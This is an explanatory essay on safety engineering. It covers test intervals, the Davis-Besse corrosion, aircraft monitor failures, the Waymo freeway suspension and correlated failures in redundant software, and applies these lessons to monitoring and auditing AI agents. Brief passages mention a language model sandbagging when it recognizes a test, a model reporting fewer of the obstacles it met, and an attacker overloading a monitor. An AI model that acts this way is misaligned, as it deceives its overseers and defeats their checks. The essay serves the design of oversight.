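Suppose a single channel, meaning one sensor, controller and valve with no backup, develops undetected dangerous faults at a constant rate of λ per hour. The operator tests it every τ hours and repairs whatever the test finds. Just after a test, the channel works. After *t* hours, the probability that it has a hidden fault is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. The probability therefore rises almost in a straight line from zero to λτ, and its average is half the final value:

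average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ ÷ 2

A *demand* is an occasion on which the equipment has to act. The formula makes intuitive sense because a fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010) derives a general version for systems with several channels.

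Monitoring reduces λ, because only the faults it misses have to wait for a test. Suppose the total rate of dangerous failures is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one in 11 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests and no monitoring the average is 10⁻⁵ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.044. The table gives the results for other combinations of monitoring and testing:

| Coverage of the monitor | Yearly tests | Six-monthly tests | Monthly tests |
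|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.0037 |
| 90% | 0.0044 | 0.0022 | 0.00037 |
| 95% | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.00018 |
| 99% | 0.00044 | 0.00022 | 0.000037 |

Halving the test interval has the same effect as halving the share of faults that the monitor misses. Starting from 90% coverage and yearly tests, the operator can reach 0.0022 either by testing every six months or by raising coverage to 95%. Monthly tests with no monitor are slightly better than yearly tests with 90% coverage.

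These are averages, and the probability just before a test is twice as high. The table also leaves out the time to repair faults that the monitor detects. If each repair takes 24 hours and the pipeline keeps running without protection, repairs add about 0.00024 at 99% coverage, which is more than half of the 0.00044 due to hidden faults.

### Tests that miss some faults

The formula assumes that the test finds every fault, but thorough tests are often impractical. Brissaud and colleagues point out that they can be expensive, may require stopping production, and can damage or destroy the device. A gas detector can be fully tested only under real conditions, and releasing toxic gas may create more danger than the test prevents. Operators therefore often rely on partial tests, such as a visual inspection or closing a valve a quarter of the way.

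An occasional full test can reveal how many failures partial tests miss. In a case study by Brissaud and colleagues, technicians checked oxygen sensors partially every three months and fully once a year. Over four years, the partial tests found 16 failures and the full tests found 35. About 38 of these 51 failures, or three-quarters, should have begun before the last partial test of the year. The partial tests found 16 of those 38, so their detection rate was about 42%.

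Faults that neither the monitor nor the test can find remain until a real demand, or until somebody replaces the equipment. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, include them by adding a term to the formula. For a single channel, leaving out the small contribution from repairs, it becomes:

average probability ≈ (λ₁ × test interval ÷ 2) + (λ₂ × service life ÷ 2)

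Here λ₁ is the rate of faults that only the test finds, and λ₂ is the rate of faults that only a demand reveals. In one of their examples, a channel has 2.7 dangerous failures per million hours. The monitor detects half of them, and a test every six months finds 90% of the rest. The remaining 5% of all dangerous failures stay hidden for up to eight years.

The average probability of failure is about 0.0075, and that 5% accounts for 63% of it. Testing every three months instead of every six would lower the probability by only 18%, while raising the share of faults that the test finds from 90% to 95% would lower it by 30%. Even constant testing could not bring it below about 0.0047, because every test would miss the same faults. An operator who already tests often may therefore gain more from using a different test than from running the current one more often.

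### The hidden corrosion at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, ran for years with damage that its leak monitoring could not detect and its inspections did not reach. The plant cools its reactor with water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Dozens of metal nozzles pass through the vessel head, the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle cracks, water leaks out, turns to steam and leaves the acid behind.

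The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later appointed a task force to find out why nobody had prevented the damage. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, published in September 2002, engineers expected dry acid crystals to do little harm. But tests had shown that acid in solution could eat away about 4 inches of steel a year.

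The plant was allowed to leak up to 1 gallon of water a minute from unidentified sources. A leak through the wall of the cooling system, such as from a cracked nozzle, was forbidden at any size and required immediate shutdown. But measuring how much water was missing could not show where it had leaked out. The measurement was also so imprecise that the estimate could swing between positive and negative numbers from day to day, according to GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress.

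FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later calculated that the nozzle next to the worst corrosion had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the 1-gallon limit. The plant's total unidentified leakage rarely exceeded a fifth of the limit. An alarm set at the limit could not have detected the leak, however reliably the instruments worked.

Other measurements did change. From 1998 to 2002, the radiation monitors in the leak detection system malfunctioned hundreds of times, and staff found boric acid and rust in their filters. Staff also cleaned boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. They treated these problems as maintenance work, replacing filters and moving the monitors' air sampling points, but did not find the leaking nozzle. The NRC task force concluded that staff should have recognized rust-colored deposits on the vessel head as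 a sign of corroding steel.

The periodic test was a visual inspection of the head when the plant shut down to refuel, about every two years. Staff pushed a camera through small openings, and in 1996 an engineer estimated that they could inspect only 50% to 60% of the head. In 2000, acid deposits blocked the camera's view of some nozzles, and cleaning left deposits near the center. The interval was also too long for the worst case, because corrosion at 4 inches a year could remove 8 inches of steel between inspections and the head was 6.63 inches thick.

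In 1993, the nuclear industry concluded that inspections would find leaking nozzles well before they caused serious damage. The NRC agreed, but neither verified that the inspections could find leaks that early.

#### The decision to keep running

In early 2001, inspectors at another plant found cracks running around several nozzles. Such cracks could cause a nozzle to break off. In August, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refueling, at the end of March 2002. By the end of November, inspectors had found cracked nozzles at all the other reactors from the same manufacturer.

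NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. FirstEnergy then offered to stop by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke off. The NRC accepted. According to GAO, the NRC estimated that the extra seven weeks would add about a one-in-200,000 chance of damage to the reactor core. The calculation covered nozzles breaking off but not corrosion of the head.

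After the shutdown, inspectors found cracks in several nozzles. In early March, one of these nozzles tipped sideways while workers were repairing it, although more than 6 inches of steel should have held it in place. A cavity beside it went all the way through the steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was still holding back the reactor's water, and it was not designed to do that. The inspectors had been looking for cracks, and the workers found the cavity only because of the repair.

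#### What the inquiries concluded

The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. The NRC, the plant and the industry had not learned enough from earlier leaks, the plant had neglected safety problems, and the NRC had failed to put together the information it already had. GAO criticized the decision to delay the shutdown. It described a "Catch-22" in which the NRC believed it needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown for breach of the leakage rule, but could get that proof only by shutting the plant down.

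The NRC's inspector general went further, finding that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. Meserve (2003) replied on behalf of the commission, which he chaired, in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He denied that money had come before safety and wrote that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern about the cracks. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and he thought it unfair to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody knew about at the time. He accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner.

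Meserve's defense is reasonable for the cracks, but delaying a test prolongs exposure to every fault that the test might reveal, including those missing from the risk estimate. The estimate left out corrosion, and it is hard to argue that this risk was clear only in hindsight, since the industry and the NRC had discussed this kind of corrosion in 1993.

Some of the evidence for continuing to operate the plant was also false. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), FirstEnergy agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million to defer prosecution. The company admitted that the government could prove FirstEnergy employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running.

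The NRC then required vulnerable plants to use inspection methods that can find cracks before they leak. In 2010, a required inspection at Davis-Besse again found cracked nozzles, this time before they led to similar damage.

### When a small leak is a reliable warning

Nuclear engineers sometimes justify operating with certain high-pressure pipes by arguing that a detectable leak will come before a dangerous break, an argument they call *leak-before-break*. According to EPRI, the power industry's research institute, they must show that a crack through the pipe wall would leak detectably long before it grew large enough to break the pipe. If the NRC approves the analysis, the plant's design does not have to allow for the dynamic effects of that pipe breaking, as the NRC's *Leak-Before-Break Evaluation Procedures* explain.

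The usual US method includes explicit safety margins. Engineers assume a crack that leaks ten times as fast as the smallest leak the plant can reliably detect, and they must show that a crack twice as long would still be stable. If the plant can detect a leak of 1 gallon a minute, the assumed crack leaks 10 gallons a minute, which is 400 times the leak rate of the nozzle at Davis-Besse.

The argument depends on a known relationship between the leak and the danger. In a suitable pipe, a longer crack leaks faster, so the warning gets stronger as the danger grows. At Davis-Besse, a small leak caused severe corrosion, which could get worse without the leak growing much. EPRI reports that later events led the industry to question leak-before-break for pipe welds made of certain nickel alloys, which are also used to weld reactor nozzles.

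An operator of AI agents might similarly argue that minor errors will give warning of a serious one. To support this, the operator would have to show that the same flaw causes both, that the minor errors come first, and that the monitor will detect them early enough. Operators have no equivalent of fracture mechanics for calculating the margins. An agent may delete the wrong customer's records without first making a small mistake of the same kind. Waymo's first known school bus violation, for example, was already dangerous.

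### Periodic tests for AI systems

A periodic test of an AI system has to find failures without relying on the monitor's alarms. Developers and operators can do this in several ways.

**Repeated evaluations** test the system on tasks with known correct answers, on a schedule or after each update. For example, OpenAI's 2026 tests of GPT-6.2 revealed the increase in unreported obstacles. The operator can compare versions directly, but learns only about failures that the tasks can trigger and the scoring can detect.

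**Random audits** check a sample of real outputs, whether or not the monitor raised an alarm. They can reveal failures that nobody thought to include in an evaluation, but they are inefficient when failures are rare. Suppose a company's agent takes a million actions a month, and the monitor misses one dangerous error among them. If staff check 10,000 random actions a month, they will find a missed error about once every eight years. If they know that all the dangerous errors occur among the agent's 20,000 monthly deletions and check 10,000 of those instead, they will find one about every two months.

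The school bus cameras in Austin provided a similar independent check in 2025, but their footage was not a random sample of Waymo's driving and could reveal only failures near a bus.

**Planted failures** test the monitor itself. The operator inserts a known bad output, such as a fabricated record of a forbidden deletion, and checks whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether the alarm reaches the right person. OpenAI's impossible coding tasks from 2025 similarly test whether a monitor detects cheating.

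The test-interval formula applies well to monitors that break down. Suppose a monitor silently loses access to the agent's logs once a year on average. If the operator plants a failure once a month, the monitor will be broken about 4% of the time. Planting one every day reduces this to about 0.14%. The planted failures have to be harmless, and catching obvious ones does not show that the monitor can detect subtle ones.

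**Comparison with delayed outcomes** checks a system's outputs against correct answers that arrive after it has acted. NHTSA did this in 2026 when it checked Waymo's school bus fix against later incidents. Faults stay hidden longer because of the delay. If a hospital reviews its predictions monthly and each outcome takes 30 days to arrive, a new fault will go unnoticed for about 45 days on average, even if a single review is enough to reveal it.

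These methods can also check one another. The annual test of the oxygen sensors showed how many failures the quarterly checks missed, and an occasional careful audit can do the same for a nightly automated evaluation.

### How far the comparison holds

Repeating the same test makes sense for a valve, because a valve that passes can later wear out and stick. An AI model does not wear out. If nobody changes it, its flaws are there from the first day, and repeating the same evaluation will mostly give the same results, apart from random variation in its answers.

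Suppose one task in 100,000 triggers a dangerous flaw in a model. An evaluation with 1,000 randomly chosen tasks has a 1% chance of including such a task. If the developer repeats those 1,000 tasks every month for a year, the chance is still 1%. With 1,000 new tasks each month, it rises to 11%. Testing an unchanged model on new tasks is therefore much more useful than repeating the same ones.

A flaw that was harmless during testing can become dangerous when the inputs change. For example, a fault in how a self-driving car responds to school buses could become dangerous when the summer holidays end. An operator should test again before a system enters a new city, serves a new group of users or gains access to a new tool, even if the next scheduled test is months away.

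Updates can also introduce flaws, and the same formula applies to them. Suppose a developer releases 12 updates a year at irregular times, and one in 20 introduces a dangerous flaw that the monitor misses. If tests every three months find all such flaws and the developer fixes them at once, the system will have a hidden flaw about 7% of the time. Running the same tests before each release would catch these flaws before they reached anyone. For example, a suitable test before Waymo's August 2025 release could have caught the school bus fault.

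Repairs to AI models are also less predictable than repairs to hardware. Replacing a stuck valve with a working one restores the channel to its original condition, but a model retrained to remove one flaw may have others, and the original flaw may still occur in situations that the retraining did not cover. The developer therefore needs to repeat the earlier tests after a repair and add new ones.

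Unlike a valve, a language model might also recognize a test and behave differently, for example by giving wrong answers on purpose. If it hides a dangerous behavior whenever it recognizes a test, that behavior belongs with the faults that only a real demand reveals, and more frequent testing will not find it. Audits of ordinary work are a better way to look for it because they take place after the model has acted and do not change its situation.

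## What must happen after an alarm

An alarm that sounds after an AI agent has deleted the wrong records is too late to prevent the loss. An operator therefore has to know how much time there is to act on an alarm and what to do in that time.

### The time available

In IEC 61508, the *process safety time* is the time between a dangerous failure and the harmful event, if no safety function acts. ISO 26262 calls much the same period in road vehicles the *fault-tolerant time interval*. The basic requirement is:

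detection time + response time < time from fault to harm

Detection time includes any wait until the monitor's next check. Response time lasts until the response has taken effect.

Suppose a driverless car is traveling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) on a motorway, and its software fails to register a stopped truck 150 metres ahead. The car would hit the truck in 5 seconds. But it needs 75 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so the brakes must engage within the first 75 metres, or 2.5 seconds. If a monitor takes 2 seconds to confirm that two sensors disagree, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to engage, the car stops 6 metres short of the truck.

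On a wet road, the car may brake at only 4 metres per second squared. It then needs 112.5 metres to stop, and the brakes must take hold within 1.25 seconds. The same monitor is now about a second too slow, and the car hits the truck at 36 mph. The wet road reduces the monitor's effective coverage without changing its coverage. If the operator limits the car to half its speed in the rain, the car has about 8 seconds before it must brake.

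Whether an alarm comes in time also depends on the distance at which the monitor works. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor for pedestrian detection in a driving simulator. The monitor's rule required the software to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 difficult scenarios the software broke this rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures, including one in which low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds. At 22 mph, a car that brakes as hard as the one on the dry motorway needs about 8 metres to stop, so an alarm at 30 metres leaves 2 seconds to start braking. At 67 mph, an alarm at 30 metres is too late even if the brakes engage instantly.

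Software can cause harm faster still. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's only records in under a second, and another model reviews the agent's log every ten minutes. Even if the reviewer recognizes every wrongful deletion, which is 100% coverage, its effective coverage is zero because the records are already gone. The review can still limit the damage. If the agent wrongly deletes one record per second and an alarm stops it after five minutes, about 300 records are lost.

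Other errors leave some time. Suppose the agent publishes a confidential file, somebody opens it five minutes later, and staff need two minutes to take it down. The review must come within three minutes of the error, and it does so 30% of the time. With 99% coverage, effective coverage is therefore about 30%. Reviewing the log every minute would raise it to 99%.

The operator can also give the monitor more time. If the database keeps deleted records for 24 hours, the reviewer has a day to find a mistake, provided nobody needs the records sooner. Or the agent could wait for approval before each deletion. If it makes 20,000 deletions a month and a person spends a minute on each, the reviews would take about 330 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs.

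### Stopping and its alternatives

Stopping is the simplest response, and it suits systems that are safe when stopped, such as a factory press or an agent that edits documents. Other systems have to keep working. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a nuclear reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Stopping an agent can also do harm if it has withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another.

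*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a common arrangement in aircraft in which other equipment ignores a system's output once its monitor raises an alarm. This turns a malfunction into a loss of function. The loss may itself be dangerous, so something else has to take over the function.

#### A simpler controller

One solution is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a simpler one that engineers can verify stands by. Engineers work out the conditions from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe, and a switch must hand control to it before the system leaves those conditions.

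Suppose the unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a block of airspace flies at 20 metres per second, the switch checks its position every half second, and the simple controller needs 60 metres to turn it around. The switch must then act whenever the aircraft is within 70 metres of the boundary, because the aircraft may fly 10 metres between checks.

Aviation engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*, and the standards body ASTM describes it in F3269. On some F-16 fighters, for example, software takes over from the pilot and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It waits until almost the last moment so that it doesn't interfere with deliberate low flying.

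A simple controller must keep the system safe, but it need not do the whole job. If a hospital stops trusting a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, nurses can go back to a points score based on pulse, breathing and temperature. No simple program can finish a legal report that a language model has begun, but the service can withhold the report and pass the work to a lawyer.

#### A person

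People need time to understand a situation before they can take over. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in cars, generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 67 mph, the car travels 300 metres in that time. That delay is acceptable when the car is nearing the end of the road where it may drive itself, but too long when a stopped truck is 150 metres ahead.

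The person responding to an alarm also needs the authority to act and enough information to choose correctly. In January 2026, a Waymo remote assistant had the authority but misjudged a school bus's signals.

#### Reduced or restricted operation

The system can sometimes keep running at a lower speed or with fewer functions. Yang and Wang give the example of a car that slows down, leaves a longer gap to the car in front and prompts the driver to take over. Similarly, an AI agent could lose permission to delete files but still be allowed to read them.

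If a fault matters only in certain conditions, the operator can keep the system out of those conditions. A car with a weak rain sensor can still drive in dry weather, as long as it can reach a safe place when rain begins.

### When a false alarm causes danger

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went out of control at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. It rolled steeply to the left and right, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004). The NTSB (1997) found that the crew had let the aircraft fly too slowly as it leveled off, and that it stalled. While the pilots tried to recover, their main instrument displays went blank.

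A software monitor was intended to keep unreliable data off the aircraft's displays, according to Aviation Week's *NTSB Warns of A300*. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the alarm triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked the displays.

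The monitor worked as designed, but its designers had chosen a poor indicator of a failed connection. An airliner rolls that fast only when something has gone badly wrong, so false alarms were most likely when the pilots most needed their instruments. A false-alarm rate averaged over all flights would have looked tiny, which would have hidden this danger.

The NTSB recommended new software. In the meantime, it wanted pilots to know that the displays might go blank for several seconds, so they would turn to their standby instruments more quickly. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that the design was suitable at all. They suggest alternatives such as checksums, which can reveal that data has changed in transit without judging whether a roll rate is plausible.

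AI monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs can have the same problem, because emergencies are unfamiliar. If a car hands control to its passenger whenever a scene looks unlike its training data, it will tend to do so during an accident.

Needless braking is another danger, and small tests cannot rule it out. Yang and Wang report no false alarms in 100 ordinary driving scenarios, but if those scenarios are a random sample, the result is statistically consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a car that went through 100 such scenarios a day would brake needlessly about three times a day.

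The monitor should therefore require more evidence when a needless response would do more harm, and Littlewood and Rushby give a risk formula that includes this harm. Weak evidence can justify a message asking pilots to check a gauge, but an automatic reset of their instruments needs much stronger evidence, and perhaps a rule against resetting them during an upset.

### Operating with a known fault

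Engineers sometimes keep a system running after they find a fault. Airlines, for example, often fly aircraft with broken equipment under rules written before the equipment broke.

An airline's *minimum equipment list* names the items that may be out of service when an aircraft departs. The airline bases it on a regulator-approved master list for the aircraft type, and may make it stricter but not more lenient. An entry gives the number of items that must still work, any extra steps for pilots or mechanics, and a repair deadline. In the United States, the standard deadlines are 3, 10 or 120 days, not counting the day of discovery, and some items have their own limits. Equipment needed for safe flight must work unless the list makes an exception.

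The deadline limits how long the aircraft depends on the remaining equipment. Suppose one of two sensors has failed and the other fails once in 10,000 hours on average. The chance that the other also fails is about 0.7% over 3 days of continuous use and 2.4% over 10 days.

Nuclear plants have *limiting conditions for operation*, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs. If any of it fails, the staff have a fixed time to repair it or take another specified action. Otherwise they must shut the reactor down.

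These rules cover monitors too. For reactors like the one at Davis-Besse, the NRC's standard technical specifications require two kinds of leak detector. One measures the water that collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment building, and the other measures radioactivity in the building's air.

| What has failed | What staff must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sump monitor | Calculate the reactor's water balance every 24 hours, instead of the usual 72 | Repair within 30 days |
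| Radioactivity monitor | Analyze air samples or calculate the water balance every 24 hours | Repair within 30 days |
| Both | Prepare to shut down | Begin within 1 hour |

If the staff miss a 30-day deadline, they have 6 hours to shut the reactor down and 36 hours to bring it to a cold state.

The rule is strict when a plant loses all leak detection but fairly lenient when it loses one detector, because staff then have another way to look for leaks. That substitute has to be good enough, and the water balance at Davis-Besse was too imprecise.

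A deadline for each repair also does not limit how often the same fault can return, as one did in Davis-Besse's radiation monitors. A rule based on the number of repeated failures might have forced someone to look for the cause.

### The fuel emergency on G-VATL

On 8 February 2005, a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340-600 (G-VATL) carrying 311 people lost power in one engine over the Netherlands, about 11 hours after leaving Hong Kong for London. The tank that supplied the engine was empty, although the aircraft still carried more than 25 tonnes of fuel. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported its findings in *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007).

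#### Two computers with known faults

The A340-600 moves fuel between its eight tanks automatically. Two computers calculate which valves and pumps to operate, but only one, the master, can send commands and fuel warnings. Each computer continually checks its own health and assigns it a level, and the one with the better level becomes the master.

Between November 2004 and early February 2005, these computers reported faults on 39% of flights by the airline's A340-600s, mostly because two processors inside each computer got out of step. Airbus knew about the problem and was preparing new software. Meanwhile, crews usually reset the computer. The airline told them they did not have to log an isolated fault if one reset cleared it, and Airbus required no further investigation if the computer then passed its tests.

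On G-VATL, both computers had needed resets on the previous flight and again at the gate in Hong Kong. Soon after takeoff, the second computer reported another fault, and the reset did not work. The crew continued, believing they had one good computer. According to Littlewood and Rushby, both computers had known faults but met the minimum requirements for flight.

About three hours into the flight, the automatic transfers stopped. Barnett concludes that the second computer was probably the master and could no longer send commands and warnings. The first computer could still send data, but it probably had a worse health level because of earlier faults, so it did not take over. The evidence did not show why the outputs had failed, and both computers later passed bench tests.

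#### The missing warnings

The crew should have received at least four warnings before the engine lost power:

| Time (UTC) | Event that should have triggered a warning |
|---|---|
| 19:41 | Fuel does not move from the center tank |
| 01:28 | Fuel does not move from the tail tank |
| 02:28 | Fuel does not move from the outer wing tanks |
| 02:58 | The tank for engine 1 falls to 1,000 kg |

The tank was empty by 03:28, and the engine lost power less than a minute later. The crew therefore had nearly eight hours to prevent the failure, and the response would have been quick. When a second engine began to lose power at 03:40, the captain opened the valves that let the engines share fuel, and the second engine recovered within seconds.

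The aircraft also had an independent low-fuel warning. Two other computers measured the fuel and were designed to send a signal when the tank held somewhere between 704 and 840 kg. At the rate the tank was emptying, the signal would have come 21 to 25 minutes before the engine lost power. But the flight warning computers were programmed to ignore it unless both fuel control computers had failed. One fuel control computer was still sending data, so no warning appeared.

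Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because the control computers could measure the fuel more accurately. If so, they chose badly, because a false alarm on G-VATL would have required the crew to do little more than check the fuel display, whereas a false alarm on Flight 903 took away the pilots' instruments.

The pilots looked at that display six times, for no more than about 12 seconds each time. When they last looked, at 03:02, the tank was already below 1,000 kg. The figure should have been amber, but its color, too, depended on the master computer, so it was probably the usual green. The pilots were not required to check how the fuel was distributed, and the total was normal.

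The response was also hard to monitor. At 03:47, the pilots began to transfer fuel by hand. The transfer worked, but the arrows that should have shown the fuel moving did not appear, because they also depended on the master. The pilots thought the transfer had failed and tried other procedures. They diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely on three engines.

#### What changed afterwards

Within two days, the airline told crews to start a manual fuel transfer if any of the four tanks that feed the engines held less than 1,500 kg. Airbus then advised pilots to check the fuel display every 30 minutes, according to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *AAIB Bulletin S1/2005* (2005). On G-VATL, 1,500 kg would have lasted about 45 minutes, so these checks would have left at least 15 minutes to act.

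Airbus later changed the system so that the independent warning could sound regardless of the state of the control computers. The European regulator, EASA (2006), described the original fault as "unannunciated", meaning the crew received no notice of it. Littlewood and Rushby propose monitoring the distribution of fuel between the tanks, which could have raised an alarm hours earlier.

The emergency shows a weakness in rules that treat each component as either working or failed. The master computer could calculate correctly but could not send the results, and the system still counted it as fit to be master. Frequent false alarms had also made the problem harder to notice, because crews had learned to treat a fault in these computers as routine. Permission to operate with a fault should depend on whether the remaining equipment can detect the next failure, warn someone and carry out the response.

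### Waymo's freeway suspension

In November 2026, Waymo and California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted where the company's cars could drive in response to a known problem. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. An officer had to swerve in front of it, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

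On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The same day, Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued rides on city streets and freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Engadget, 2026) describes such tests as an option outside California.

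There is a good argument for stopping only the freeway rides. A car that stops because it cannot interpret some traffic cones may cause a serious crash in a freeway lane but is usually just a nuisance on a city street. Lower speeds also leave more time to correct a mistake. But the restriction does not remove the fault, and city streets have construction workers and police officers too, so Waymo still needs evidence that its cars handle such situations safely there.

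The response was also slow compared with how quickly the problem recurred. The second incident came one day after the first, while the suspension came six days after the first. The DMV said both incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). As with G-VATL's computers, a fault had returned after an apparent fix.

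The freeway ban has no end date and stays in place until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The ban doesn't need the deadline that a minimum equipment list does, because it keeps the cars away from the danger, whereas an aircraft on such a list keeps flying with the fault.

The pressure to end the suspension is commercial. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, said freeways matter to Waymo mainly because of airport trips, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He welcomed the ban as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before".

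### When an AI system loses its monitor

An AI service's monitor can also fail while the AI seems to work normally. For example, the model that reviews an agent's actions may stop responding, or the agent's log may stop recording.

The service's developers have to decide in advance whether it will *fail closed*, blocking every action that the monitor has not approved, or *fail open*, letting actions go ahead unchecked. Failing closed is safer for irreversible actions, but a broken monitor can then shut down a service on which people depend. Failing open keeps the service running, but an attacker may be able to remove the protection by overloading the monitor.

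AI developers and regulators do not appear to have published a rule like the one for leak detectors. Such a rule would require a substitute check while a service's monitor is not working and limit how long the service may run without it. An operator can write its own rule, starting from the number of failures it can tolerate.

Suppose the company from the earlier example, which can tolerate one of its agent's 100 dangerous errors a month, has a monitor that prevents 99.5% of them. On average, half an error a month still gets through, which leaves room for another half. Without the monitor, the agent makes a dangerous error about every seven hours, so the company can run it unmonitored for only about three and a half hours a month. If the monitor prevents 99%, the company can't run the agent unmonitored at all.

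The company could adopt the following rule:

1. As soon as the monitor fails, the agent loses permission to take irreversible actions.
2. Staff check the agent's other actions before they take effect, as far as they have time, and the agent postpones the rest.
3. If the monitor is not working again within three hours, the agent stops.
4. All outages in a month count toward the same limit.

The fourth part deals with recurring faults. If each outage had its own three-hour limit, ten outages a month could add up to 30 hours. Without the other precautions, the agent would make about four dangerous errors in that time.

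A monitor that only provides evidence can be out of service for longer, but the operator should later check any stored records from that period.

All of this depends on noticing that the monitor has failed. Many services use a *heartbeat*, a regular signal that a program is running. A heartbeat would not have been enough on G-VATL, where the master computer was still running when its warnings stopped reaching the crew. A planted failure is a better test because it also shows whether alarms arrive.

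## When the monitor and the system fail together

Suppose a system fails dangerously in one case in 1,000, and its monitor is reported to miss one failure in 1,000. The monitor's figure probably comes from a set of test failures, and the system's own failures may be harder to detect. If the monitor misses a tenth of those, one case in 10,000 ends in an undetected failure. That is 100 times the rate of one in a million obtained by multiplying the first two figures.

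### Programs that fail on the same cases

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program for the same task, and a vote among the versions decides the output. Estimates of the result's reliability used to be based on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

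Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another version they had checked thoroughly.

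Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened on fewer than 130. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some pairs failed together much more often than others. Version 20, from California, failed 936 tests, or about one in 1,000. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. But version 20 failed all 323 of the tests that version 8 failed. Version 24 failed 260 tests, but never one that a Virginia version also failed. Two programs' failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often they fail together. Comparing the outputs of versions 8 and 20 might still have exposed some of the failures, because two programs can give different wrong answers on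 the same test.

Some students made the same mistakes because they misunderstood the same things. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

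Proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. The programs were short, the programmers were students, and there was only one task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other software. But the experiment does show that engineers cannot take independence for granted, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that the most critical systems need. Knight and Leveson's results don't show that extra versions are useless, and Littlewood and Rushby point out that the benefits can be considerable on average. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that the issue is topical again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

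### Hard cases and shared parts

Eckhardt and Lee proposed an explanation in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions developed by different methods. Each case has a *difficulty* for each method, which is the probability that a program developed by that method fails on it. For two programs A and B:

probability that both fail = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance of the two difficulties

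The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too.

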